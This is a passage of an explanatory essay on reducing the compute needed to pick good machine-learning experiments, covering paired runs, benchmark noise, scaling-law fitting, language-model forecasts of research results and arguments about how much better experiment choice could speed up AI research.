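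### Reducing noise without more computing power

One way to get more from the same runs is to pair them, training the old and new recipes with the same seed so that some of the luck cancels. When each result has a variance of σ² and the correlation between the paired results is r, the variance of their difference is:

σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r)

The number of runs needed is proportional to 1 − r, where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 halves it, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it tenfold.

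Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing whenever possible. It should help most when both methods can share the largest source of noise, which in their experiments was the split between training and test examples. The benefit may be small for the final loss of a language model, though. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that different initial weights still produced 86% of the full variance when the data order was fixed, and different data orders produced 77% when the initial weights were fixed. Sharing the data order alone would therefore give an r of about 0.14, and sharing the initial weights alone about 0.23. These figures are rough, since each measurement used only five models.

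Sharing both would make two runs of the same recipe nearly identical. But earlier work cited there found that a small instability can produce most of the variation in final loss, and almost any change to a recipe could trigger one. The seed noise in two runs' final scores may not cancel even if their loss curves rise and fall together, as in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment.

Choosing a better measurement can help much more. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) evaluated 465 language models on 30 benchmarks. They defined a benchmark's signal as the difference between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few saved versions from its training run. This noise requires no extra training to measure, and in 20 training runs of billion-parameter models it closely tracked the noise from different seeds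 and data orders. The ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how well small models ranked data recipes for large ones, while neither signal nor noise alone was predictive.

A benchmark score is usually the share of questions a model gets right, so each answer counts only as right or wrong. Heineman and colleagues instead used bits per byte, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer. Two small models that fail every math problem both get the usual score of zero, but they may give different probabilities to the correct solutions, so bits per byte can still distinguish them. The table compares how well the two scores, measured on models with 150 million parameters, predict the ranking of models with a billion.

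| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Pairs ranked correctly, usual score | Pairs ranked correctly, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
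| Average score on all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

The average score's signal-to-noise ratio roughly triples. The number of runs needed falls with the square of this ratio, so a team could rank small models with the same confidence using about a tenth as many runs. But the share of pairs ranked correctly at the larger size rises by only 7 percentage points, which suggests noise in the small runs was not the main cause of the remaining errors.

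Part of the improvement in the table may also come from an easier target, because the same score ranks both the small and the large models. Magnusson and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer to score only the small models, then predicted the large models' ordinary accuracy. On two programming benchmarks, the share of pairs ranked correctly still rose from near chance to about 80%. On two math benchmarks, it stayed near chance and rose above 80% only when they scored the large models by that probability too. A team that cares about correct math answers could therefore be misled by how well small runs predict the probability.

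Heineman and colleagues also reduced noise by averaging each model's score over several late checkpoints. When they used models with 60 million parameters to predict the ranking at a billion parameters, this raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of all tasks. Dropping noisy questions by using just 16 of the subjects in MMLU improved prediction by 2.6 percentage points over the full test. Half of the 20 subjects known to have many mislabeled questions were among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios.

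Another way to save compute is to test several changes in the same runs, as in the earlier example with ten yes-or-no choices. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* trained small models with 16 combinations of ingredients and two seeds for each. Every comparison used all 32 runs and had a standard error of about 0.0013 nats. A separate experiment on one ingredient would need 32 runs to be as precise, while this design gave 15 comparisons from 32 runs. Because one of 15 comparisons may look good by luck, an effect had to exceed about 0.0043 nats to stand out from the noise.

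### An example of runs saved

Suppose a new recipe's true advantage on a benchmark is half the standard deviation of the noise, and a team wants at most a 5% chance of picking the worse recipe. The team needs 22 runs of each recipe, by the calculation in the section on finding the best candidate. The table shows how many it needs if it pairs its runs with r = 0.2, finds a measurement with half the noise relative to the effect, or does both.

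| Design | Runs of each recipe | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, original measurement | 22 | 44 |
| Paired runs | 18 | 36 |
| Better measurement | 6 | 12 |
| Paired runs and better measurement | 5 | 10 |

If the team can also stop every run halfway without shrinking the advantage relative to the noise, the ten runs use as much computing power as five full ones, so the team needs about a ninth of the original amount. DataDecide gives some support for stopping early, since partly trained models predicted the best recipe as well as smaller, fully trained ones that had used the same computation. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging recent checkpoints made early decisions more reliable at almost every stage of training.

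Only a team that does not already use these methods could make this ninefold saving. The saving applies only to finding out which recipe is better at the size tested.

### Fitting a curve across several sizes

A team can anticipate a change in the ranking by training each recipe at several sizes and extending the trend, which is called a scaling law. A common form is L = A/C^α + E, where L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and A, α and E are numbers fitted to the runs. The team can then use a second curve to predict benchmark accuracy from loss.

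Unlike a ranking at one size, curves fitted to each recipe's results at several sizes can predict that the ranking will change at larger sizes. But when Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, none chose recipes better than ranking them at a single size with the same amount of computation. One likely reason is that extending a curve magnifies noise. Suppose a team draws a straight line through results at two sizes and extends it by the same distance again. The prediction is twice the second result minus the first. If each result has independent noise with variance σ², the prediction's variance is 4σ² + σ² = 5σ². The team would need five times as many runs at each size to make the prediction as precise as a single measurement. Extending the line by twice the distance raises the factor to 13. Fitting curves is therefore better only when rankings change enough between sizes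 to make up for the added noise.

The choice of runs affects how much a curve can reveal. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, treat this as a problem of optimal experimental design. Their method, SL², starts with a few of the cheapest runs and finds several curves that fit them. It then scores each remaining run as follows:

score = expected fall in the squared prediction error at the target size / cost^0.4

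Because of the exponent, a run that costs ten times as much has to reduce the error only about 2.5 times as much to get the same score. A run can score well by making one curve more precise or by helping to tell apart curves that agree at small sizes but disagree at the target. SL² fits the curves again after each run, then chooses the next run. D-optimal design, a classical alternative, makes the fitted numbers as precise as possible overall, even if some of them hardly affect the prediction the team needs.

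Li and colleagues tested SL² on 65 scaling-law problems by letting it choose from runs that other researchers had already completed. Overall, SL² predicted large-scale results better than choosing runs at random, choosing the runs that needed the least compute first, or using two classical designs. With about 10% of the total training budget, it often predicted almost as well as a fit to every run. One task was to find the best learning rate and batch size for a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. SL² found settings with low loss using 1% of the total budget for the 2,702 available runs, and took an average of 1.3 seconds to choose each run.

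The tenfold saving is relative to fitting every run in the pool, and a competent researcher choosing by hand would probably skip many of those runs too. The user also has to specify which family of curves SL² fits. If the real trend changes shape beyond the largest run SL² can choose, the fitted curves may all give similar predictions and still be wrong.

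## Predicting results before running the experiment

A team can also use what it already knows to forecast results without any small runs. As in the earlier example with 16 favorites, a good shortlist saves far more runs when the team can't test candidates in pools. A shortlist of 32 that is certain to include the one helpful change among the 1,024 supplies 5 of the 10 bits the team needs. Without noise, that cuts pooled runs from 10 to 5 and the average number of one-at-a-time tests from about 512 to about 16.

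The same knowledge saves more runs when results are noisy. Gaining those five bits would take at least ten pooled runs if 10% of results are wrong, and more than 170 if 40% are.

### The cost of a confident mistake

Shortlists are sometimes wrong, and the damage depends on how much the team trusts them. Let p be the true probability of each hypothesis and q the probability that the team gives it. A team that chooses the best pools for q has to gain more bits, on average, than one that knows p. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

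extra bits = Σ p × log₂(p/q)

Suppose the team is 99% sure that the helpful change is among its 32 favorites. The table shows how many noise-free pooled runs the team needs on average, ignoring rounding to whole runs.

| How often such shortlists are right | Runs if the team is 99% sure | Runs if the team knows the true rate | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 90% | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
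| 50% | 10.8 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 9.9 | 5.5 |

With no shortlist, the team would need 10 runs. A shortlist that is right half the time still helps a team that knows this, but the overconfident team would be faster without it. The overconfident team gives each change outside the shortlist a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so it needs about 17 runs to find the helpful change if it is there. A team that was 100% sure of the shortlist would never look outside it.

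The same mistake does much less harm when the team tests candidates one at a time without noise. Only the order of the tests matters then, so a useless shortlist wastes at most 32 runs. Noise makes overconfidence more harmful again, because the team can blame a failure on bad luck. If the team is 99% sure that a change helps, and 20% of results are wrong, it needs four failures in a row to conclude that the change is probably useless.

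### No free lunch

Without some prior knowledge, no method of choosing experiments is better than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in 1997 for searches over a finite list of candidates with a finite set of possible scores. Their no-free-lunch theorem applies when every possible way of assigning scores to candidates is equally likely. Any two search methods that never test a candidate twice then have the same chance of producing any given series of scores.

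A case with three candidates, A, B and C, shows why. Each either wins or loses, so there are eight possible assignments. If A wins, four assignments remain, and B and C each win in two of them. The same is true if A loses. Whichever candidate the team picks next therefore has an even chance of winning, so a method that avoids everything similar to past winners does as well as one that seeks it out.

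Treating all assignments as equally likely is a strong assumption. It implies that knowing the score at one learning rate doesn't help predict the score at a slightly higher one. But in real training, similar settings tend to have similar scores, which helps explain why 61 of 65 teams beat random search in the tuning competition described earlier. The theorem does mean that cleverness alone can't give an experimenter an advantage on every problem, because any advantage has to come from assumptions that fit the problem.

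### How well people and models forecast AI results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, compared how well experts and language models predict research results. They took pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which had won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and added a program that searched for related earlier papers. This system picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about 51% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning.

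Twenty-five researchers in language processing also judged 45 of the pairs. Five of them judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers would have raised the human score only to 60%. This suggests that quick expert opinions on such pairs are close to guesses. But a difference of seven pairs is weak evidence that the system is better than experts in general, and researchers can think for much longer than nine minutes before starting a project.

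Published results could have leaked into a model's training data, so Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 unpublished comparisons between a new idea and its baseline. It predicted 21 correctly (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards in language processing. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on most of the pairs and tested it on 869 others. The model picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. The study did not include human forecasters.

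Both studies tested a model on each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted the pair as wrong if the two answers were inconsistent. Random answers would score 25% under this rule, so a score near 50% can still reflect some real ability. The experts answered each pair only once.

Other researchers have tested predictions about the effects of changing working code. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) used 18,438 pairs of machine-learning solutions to test whether models could pick the better one in each pair. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always picking the more complex solution was right 50.8% of the time.

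Newer models do better on a related task. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three language models propose changes to working solutions for eight past machine-learning competitions. They ran each change once and asked five models to predict the new score from the code and a description of the change. Across 269 changes, predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variance (a correlation of 0.70). Predictions from GPT-6 Astra explained 38%, and those from the weakest model, Kimi K3, explained 13%.

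Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes but underestimated the size of large effects. Its accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Its predictions explained 94% of the variance for classifying toxic comments but 39% for identifying dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, it expected a tenfold increase in a setting that discourages large weights to seriously hurt performance, but performance improved greatly.

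Predictions can also draw on earlier results from the same project. Jaffe and Sherburn, who created TasteVal, asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of its experiments after seeing the experiments that came before each one. Always guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, measured relative to the typical change between experiments. Noise alone would leave a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed about half the gap between these two errors.

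How a model is asked for a prediction can affect accuracy as much as which model is asked. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) showed models the first 20% of two training runs that differed in one change. For changes other than the learning rate, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the run with the lower final loss 72% of the time when asked to compare the two. When the researchers instead compared its separate forecasts for each run, it was right 54% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, on a smaller set of pairs, the scores were 94% and 62%.

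### What a forecast is worth in runs

If forecasts and true quality are both normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of pairs ranked correctly is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, the same formula as for small runs. Solving for ρ gives the correlations in the table below, except for Opus 5.5, whose correlation comes directly from its predictions. The table also gives the expected gain from picking the top-rated of 100 ideas, in standard deviations of true quality. The last column shows how many randomly chosen ideas a team would have to test, without noise, for the best of them to be as good as the top-rated idea.

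| Forecaster | Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation | Gain from 100 ideas | Equivalent number of ideas tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues' system, published ideas | 77% | 0.75 | 1.88 | 21 |
| The same system, unpublished ideas | 63.6% | 0.41 | 1.04 | 4 |
| The same system, 45 language-processing pairs | 64.4% | 0.44 | 1.10 | 4 or 5 |
| Experts on those 45 pairs | 48.9% | about 0 | about 0 | 1 |
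| Opus 5.5, changes to working code | not measured | 0.70 | 1.76 | 16 |

The difference between 77% and 63.6% accuracy is therefore large in practice. A team that tests one idea, picked using the 77% forecaster, can expect to do as well as if it had tested 21 at random, compared with four for the 63.6% forecaster.

Forecasts can also replace some of the repeated runs of each idea. A forecast whose correlation with the true effects is ρ is as informative as a test in which the ratio of the variance of true effects to the noise variance is ρ²/(1 − ρ²). If those variances are equal for a single run, a forecast with a correlation of 0.75 is as informative as 1.3 runs of each idea, and one with a correlation of 0.41 is as informative as a fifth of a run. This assumes that the forecaster's errors are independent of the noise in the runs.

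### Why curated pairs may overstate the benefit

The pairs in these studies are often easier to rank than the ideas on a real team's list. Wen and colleagues removed ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks in common. Both ideas in each pair also came from the same paper, which usually compares its own method with weaker ones. A model might learn to recognize how authors describe their own method. The researchers tested for 289 such shortcuts, including a preference for more complex ideas. When a shortcut gave the wrong answer, the system was still right 68.5% of the time on average, so shortcuts may explain part of its success but probably not all of it.

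Mule and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 43% of randomly chosen pairs would be closer than any they kept. Their model was right on 71% of pairs about one standard deviation apart and 86% of pairs about two apart. A correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual scores would produce both figures, while the overall score suggests 0.75. With a correlation of 0.6, picking the idea predicted to be best out of 100 is equivalent to testing about nine ideas and keeping the best, compared with 21 for a correlation of 0.75. The strict scoring rule lowers the model's measured accuracy, so the true correlation could be higher.

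A narrower range of ideas also makes forecasting harder. Suppose a forecaster's predictions have a correlation of 0.75 with the outcomes in a study. If the ideas on a team's list vary half as much in quality and the typical forecasting error stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.49. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would lower the score, whereas a team normally chooses among ideas that somebody expects to help. Opus 5.5 may therefore predict less accurately for a team than it did in their study. However, they ran each change only once, so noise in the outcomes probably made Opus 5.5 look less accurate than it was.

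Their data also show that the normal model is only approximate. If the correlation is 0.70 and changes are centered on zero, the model implies that predictions get the direction right 75% of the time, but Opus 5.5 achieved 82%. Converting that 82% into a correlation would give 0.84.

### Knowing which forecasts to trust

A forecaster who is often wrong can still save many runs by recognizing which forecasts are reliable, because the team can skip those experiments and run the others. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models answered 14% to 26% of them correctly, and experts in the relevant subfields answered about 20% correctly. Many questions asked for a number or a written explanation, so random guessing would often score close to zero.

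The experts and models also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. Experts were correct about 5% of the time when they thought prediction impossible and about 80% of the time when they thought it very feasible. Models were correct about 20% of the time whatever their rating. The models were more accurate on questions that the experts had rated more feasible, so the questions differed in difficulty for the models too, but the models' own ratings did not reflect this.

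However, the experts' ability to judge when they were likely to be right would eliminate only a limited number of experiments. They were right on only about 20% of all questions, so at most about a fifth of their answers could have been in the group with 80% accuracy.

Sehwag and colleagues tested models no newer than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and did not let them search the web. The more recent *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) lets agents choose their own evidence and calculations. On 16 tasks based on unpublished laboratory experiments, 12 of 13 agent configurations ranked the outcomes significantly better than chance. This result does not show whether the agents know when they are likely to be wrong. Training can improve that ability, as Igoe and colleagues showed with the small model that learned to give accurate probabilities for biology experiments.

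### Agreement with experts is a different measure

Much of AI safety research has no benchmark score to predict, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models prefer the same research proposals as experienced safety researchers. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers assigned to each. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance.

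The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68% for judgments a researcher was strongly confident in. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence pairs with scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. On the resulting 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

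The 77% figure is for experts judging clear cases, so it is a poor guide to how well they would sort a typical list of proposals. Under the normal model, 53% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' scores. If each score combines a shared view with an independent personal error, one researcher's score correlates at about 0.3 with the shared view. The shared view could also be wrong about which projects would succeed.

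Recordings of the discussions show several reasons the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, they expected different empirical results, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Better forecasting could help with the disagreements about results, but experiments can't determine how much a team should value novelty.

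*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later publications instead of individual preferences. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers from 2026. The models often chose the same topics and general methods as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts rated the proposals below the published papers, especially on expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, so the models were probably not finding good directions that people had missed. But the experts again judged how promising the ideas looked, without results from running them.

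TastyBench measures research taste by how quickly papers gain citations. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* reports that frontier models predicted citation speed poorly from a paper's core idea, and that a longer summary of the methods hardly helped. Citations depend on fashion and an author's reputation as well as results, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could pick successful experiments.

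### How research judgment is learned and lost

Much of a useful prior comes from earlier experiments. The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut argues that people learn research taste by doing experiments, and that this taste becomes outdated as the research frontier moves. Several of the forecasting studies support parts of this account.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested how much a language model learns from records of past experiments. The study collected 2,653 records from nine research setups for training new models, improving existing ones and making them run faster. Claude Opus 5 predicted the effects of changes it had not seen, with and without earlier records in its prompt. In five setups, records from the same setup raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.51 to 0.77. A forecaster with a correlation of 0.51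 would have to choose from roughly 160 candidates to expect as good a pick as a forecaster with 0.77 choosing from 16.

Access to records mattered more than the choice of model. On one setup, 13 language models had rank correlations between −0.36 and 0.62 without records and between 0.64 and 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without. Records also helped more than extra reasoning. Raising Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting improved its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting improved it to 0.89.

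Some of this knowledge carried over to other setups. Across five setups for training language models, records from the other four raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. When the model chose three of 16 candidates to run, the average loss from missing the best one fell by about half. The benefit was smaller in a search with eight rounds and 24 runs, since a less accurate forecaster also often finds a good change in 24 tries. In that search, records from other setups improved the best result by 11.6%, and records from the same setup improved it by 15.8%.

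Past results can also mislead. One change was a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights. Similar changes had mostly helped in other setups, so a simple statistical method that averaged the most similar past results predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But the new setup already used Muon, and the variant made the score worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035, apparently because it took the existing recipe into account. Understanding why a change worked can therefore help when past results are a poor guide.

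The other training experiments also suggest that judgment depends partly on familiarity with the particular field and its recent work. Mule and colleagues' model did much better than GPT-5 on language-processing pairs like those in its training data, but about the same on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction (45.7% correct under the strict scoring rule, compared with 46.0% for GPT-5). In Wen and colleagues' study, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points for GPT-4.1 but only nine for GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended almost three years earlier. GPT-3.5 was also a weaker model, so outdated knowledge may explain only part of the difference.

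Gaining experience takes computing power. The experiments behind Wang and colleagues' records used about 172,000 hours on H100 chips. A laboratory that keeps good records, including records of failures, can reuse them for every later forecast, and a language model can read thousands of them before each decision. But when a new architecture or a much larger scale makes the old results less relevant, the laboratory has to use some of its computing power to learn again what works.

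## How much faster AI research could go with better experiment choice

Suppose a share h of a team's runs succeed, meaning that each finds an improvement worth keeping, and all the improvements are worth the same. In n runs, the team finds about h × n improvements. A perfect chooser would find n, because every run would succeed. Perfect choice can therefore speed up progress by at most:

n / (h × n) = 1/h

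A team that succeeds in one run out of 20 could go at most 20 times faster, while a team that succeeds in half its runs could at most double its speed.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, derives a similar ceiling for comparing two researchers. With probability β, a researcher recognizes the best available hypothesis and tests it. Otherwise the researcher picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive. The hit rate is then:

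h = β + (1 − β) × r

If every test takes equally long, the ratio of two researchers' speeds equals the ratio of their hit rates. A researcher with a β of 0.9 is then 4.8 times as fast as one with a β of 0.1 if 10% of the hypotheses in the pool are productive, and 8.3 times as fast if 1% are. The ratio can never exceed 0.9/0.1 = 9, however rare productive hypotheses are.

Luuk also simulated researchers looking for improvements in six artificial settings, where each discovery could open up new hypotheses. The table compares a researcher with a β of 0.9 to three weaker ones.

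| β of the weaker researcher | Ceiling on the speedup | Largest speedup in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 8.9 |
| 0.009 | 100 | 55.4 |
| 0.0009 | 1,000 | 82.4 |

The weakest researcher picks almost at random but still succeeds by luck. If 1% of the pool is productive, the formula gives a speedup of 83, close to the simulated figure. When no hypotheses were useless, the researcher with a β of 0.9 was only 1.8 times as fast as the one with 0.1. The simulations use the same basic assumptions as the formula, so they check the mathematics more than how well it describes research.

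Actual forecasters would fall well short of perfect choice. Suppose a tenth of all ideas would succeed if tested, and a team has ten times as many ideas as runs, so it tests only the tenth that its forecaster rates highest. If forecasts and quality follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.75, the figure for Wen and colleagues' system on published ideas, about half the runs succeed. That is five times the success rate of random choice, whereas perfect choice would achieve ten times. With a correlation of 0.41, the system's figure for unpublished ideas, 27% succeed.

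### Where the hit-rate ceiling fails

The ceiling can be too low if some successes are worth much more than others. Suppose a team has 1,000 ideas, of which 900 are useless, 90 are worth 1 unit each, nine are worth 10 each and one is worth 100. Random choice has a hit rate of 10%, so the ceiling is tenfold. But with ten runs, the team would gain 2.8 units on average by choosing at random and 190 by choosing perfectly, about 68 times as much. With 100 runs, it would gain 28 units on average at random and 280 by choosing perfectly, which is only ten times as much. The advantage of perfect choice is largest when runs are scarce compared with good ideas, and it shrinks as the team uses up the best ones.

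A skilled experimenter can also get the same answer from a run that uses less compute, or get several answers from one run. Bordt and Pawelczyk, for example, conducted ten experiments in a single training run. If better choice raises the share of tested ideas that work from 10% to 50%, and each run uses half as much compute and tests two ideas instead of one, the team finds 20 times as many improvements with the same total compute.

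In other cases the ceiling is higher than any team could reach, because perfect choice requires knowledge that only experiments can provide. In the 1,024-candidate example, someone who already knew which change helps would need one run instead of about 512. A team that starts with no idea needs at least ten runs, so it can cut the number of runs by a factor of about 51 at most, and only if it can test many changes together in one run.

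### The case for a thousandfold gain

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) argue in *Takeoff Forecast* that better experiment choice could gain much more. The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. They asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median of eight answers was 6.25 times faster. Experiment selection, which includes coming up with ideas and interpreting results, accounted for a factor of 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that improving experiment selection alone beyond the level of the best humans could add a further factor of at least 1,000.

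They see no sign that the benefits of skill level off near the top of the human range, and they note that AI companies pay their top researchers very well. They also argue that human brains have known inefficiencies and that humans make up only a tiny part of the space of possible minds.

Kokotajlo and Lifland make another argument, which they call highly speculative. It resembles Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a century will probably last for about another. By analogy, the best possible human researcher may be about as far above today's best researchers as those researchers are above their ordinary colleagues. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, someone on them would need only a tenth of the resources to make the same progress as today's best. AI systems could then go beyond any human.

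They also answer an objection based on Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and never gets faster, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace. But choosing experiments better makes each one more valuable, so the pace of progress can more than double even if experiments take as long as before. Their answer is correct, but it doesn't show how much more valuable the experiments could be.

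A thousandfold gain is possible only if today's best researchers get at most a thousandth of the attainable value from each run. If all successes were worth the same, at most one in a thousand of their runs could be succeeding now. If one in ten succeeds, choosing every run perfectly would give a factor of 10, and the remaining factor of 100 would have to come from larger successes, runs that use less compute, or runs that answer more questions.

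Larger successes could provide a thousandfold gain only if ideas differ greatly in value and there are very many of them. If their values follow a normal distribution, a perfect chooser gains 1/ρ times as much from a list of ideas as someone whose forecasts have a correlation of ρ with the true values. A thousandfold advantage would mean that the forecasts of today's best researchers have a correlation of 0.001, which is hardly better than chance.

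The requirement is easier to meet if the values of ideas follow a power law like the one Azevedo and colleagues estimated for Bing. A perfect chooser would need about 3,000 ideas to find one worth a thousand times the average. If today's researchers already choose ten times better than chance, a perfect chooser would need about 43,000 ideas to do a thousand times better than they do. It would also need about as many new ideas for the next run, because it would already have used the best one. An AI system could write that many proposals, but it would have to rank them almost perfectly.

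Part of the speedup could come from experiments that use less computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI systems as good at coding as the best human engineers, but much faster, would speed up research 1.2 to 2 times by making experiments smaller, and another 1.2 to 2 times by wasting less computing power. For AI systems that matched the best researchers in every skill, multiplying guesses like these gave a total speedup of 417 times. They thought this was too high and used 25, based mainly on surveys. The two figures probably differ partly because the savings overlap. For example, stopping a run early saves less if the team has already made it smaller.

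A thousandfold saving in computing power would also speed up research by much less than a thousandfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a company with a tenth of its computing power would still progress at 40% of its current pace. If the same ratio held for each further tenfold cut, a thousandth of the computing power would allow about 6% of the pace. A researcher who needed a thousandth of the computing power for the same results would then progress only about 16 times faster with the original amount. TasteVal's multiplier of 2.3 is also a saving in computing power, so the increase in speed may be smaller.

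### Research taste that improves itself

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published a new model, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its central equation is:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on coding work and the computing power available for experiments. Taste is the value a researcher gets per experiment. The median researcher at a company has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. The model assumes each standard deviation of skill multiplies taste by the same factor, which works out to 1.53.

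On this scale, a researcher a thousand times better than the one at the 99.9th percentile would be more than 16 standard deviations further above the median. A survey of 12 people gave some support for a constant factor within the human range, but nobody can yet check whether it holds that far outside the range. The model also caps taste, so taste grows more slowly as it nears the cap.

Better taste leads to better AI, which may then have better taste. Let S be software efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms multiply the effect of the same computing power. The model's equation for its growth is:

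growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

Here β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and is different from Luuk's β. Suppose each doubling of S raises AI systems' taste by m doublings. If computing power and coding ability stay the same, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). Growth speeds up if m is greater than β and slows down if m is less than β. The model's developers use the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where growth speeds up.

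With the median assumptions, m is about 0.25 and β about 0.32, so each doubling of software efficiency improves taste by 19% but makes further improvements 24% harder to find. Each doubling of research speed from taste alone then takes 20% longer than the one before. The uncertainty is large, and in 38% of the simulations successive doublings get faster instead.

The value of m is based on how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range on other measures. TasteVal now measures taste more directly, but its results could support very different values of m, because leading models' saving in computing power doubled about five times as fast as their final scores. A fivefold difference in m would determine whether growth speeds up or slows down.

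### Whether more thinking can replace runs

In a comment on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Oliver Sourbut objects to treating taste as a general ability rather than something learned from experiments. Sourbut grants that thinking longer can produce better experiments, but expects the benefit to fall off quickly.

The selection formula from the section on noise supports this for a researcher who drafts many plans and picks the best. If plan quality is normally distributed, drafting a million plans instead of a thousand increases the gain by only 50%, even if the researcher can always identify the best one. But the formula doesn't account for researchers combining and refining plans, and Sourbut is unsure how quickly the benefits diminish.

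Another objection is that researchers can't replace near-frontier experiments, which are runs close in size to the largest models, because some improvements help much more at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the LSTM, an older language-model design, with the Transformer, which replaced it. In runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, switching to the Transformer helped as much as using six times the computing power. At 10¹⁷ operations, it helped as much as using 28 times the computing power, and the researchers estimated a factor of 91 at the scale at which the Transformer was introduced. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the most valuable innovations in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 also work best at large scale.

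Researchers using only small runs would have correctly chosen the Transformer but greatly underestimated its advantage. Near-frontier experiments are harder to do without when a change helps large models but has no effect on small ones or makes them worse.

### Replies to the computing-power objection

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examined how far a shortage of computing power would limit AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a standard formula from economics:

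speed of progress = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and L is the amount of thinking, both set to 1 at today's levels. Here ρ measures how easily thinking can replace computing power, and is not a correlation. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows, so with K still at 1, the speed cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are.

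| ρ | Maximum speed compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |

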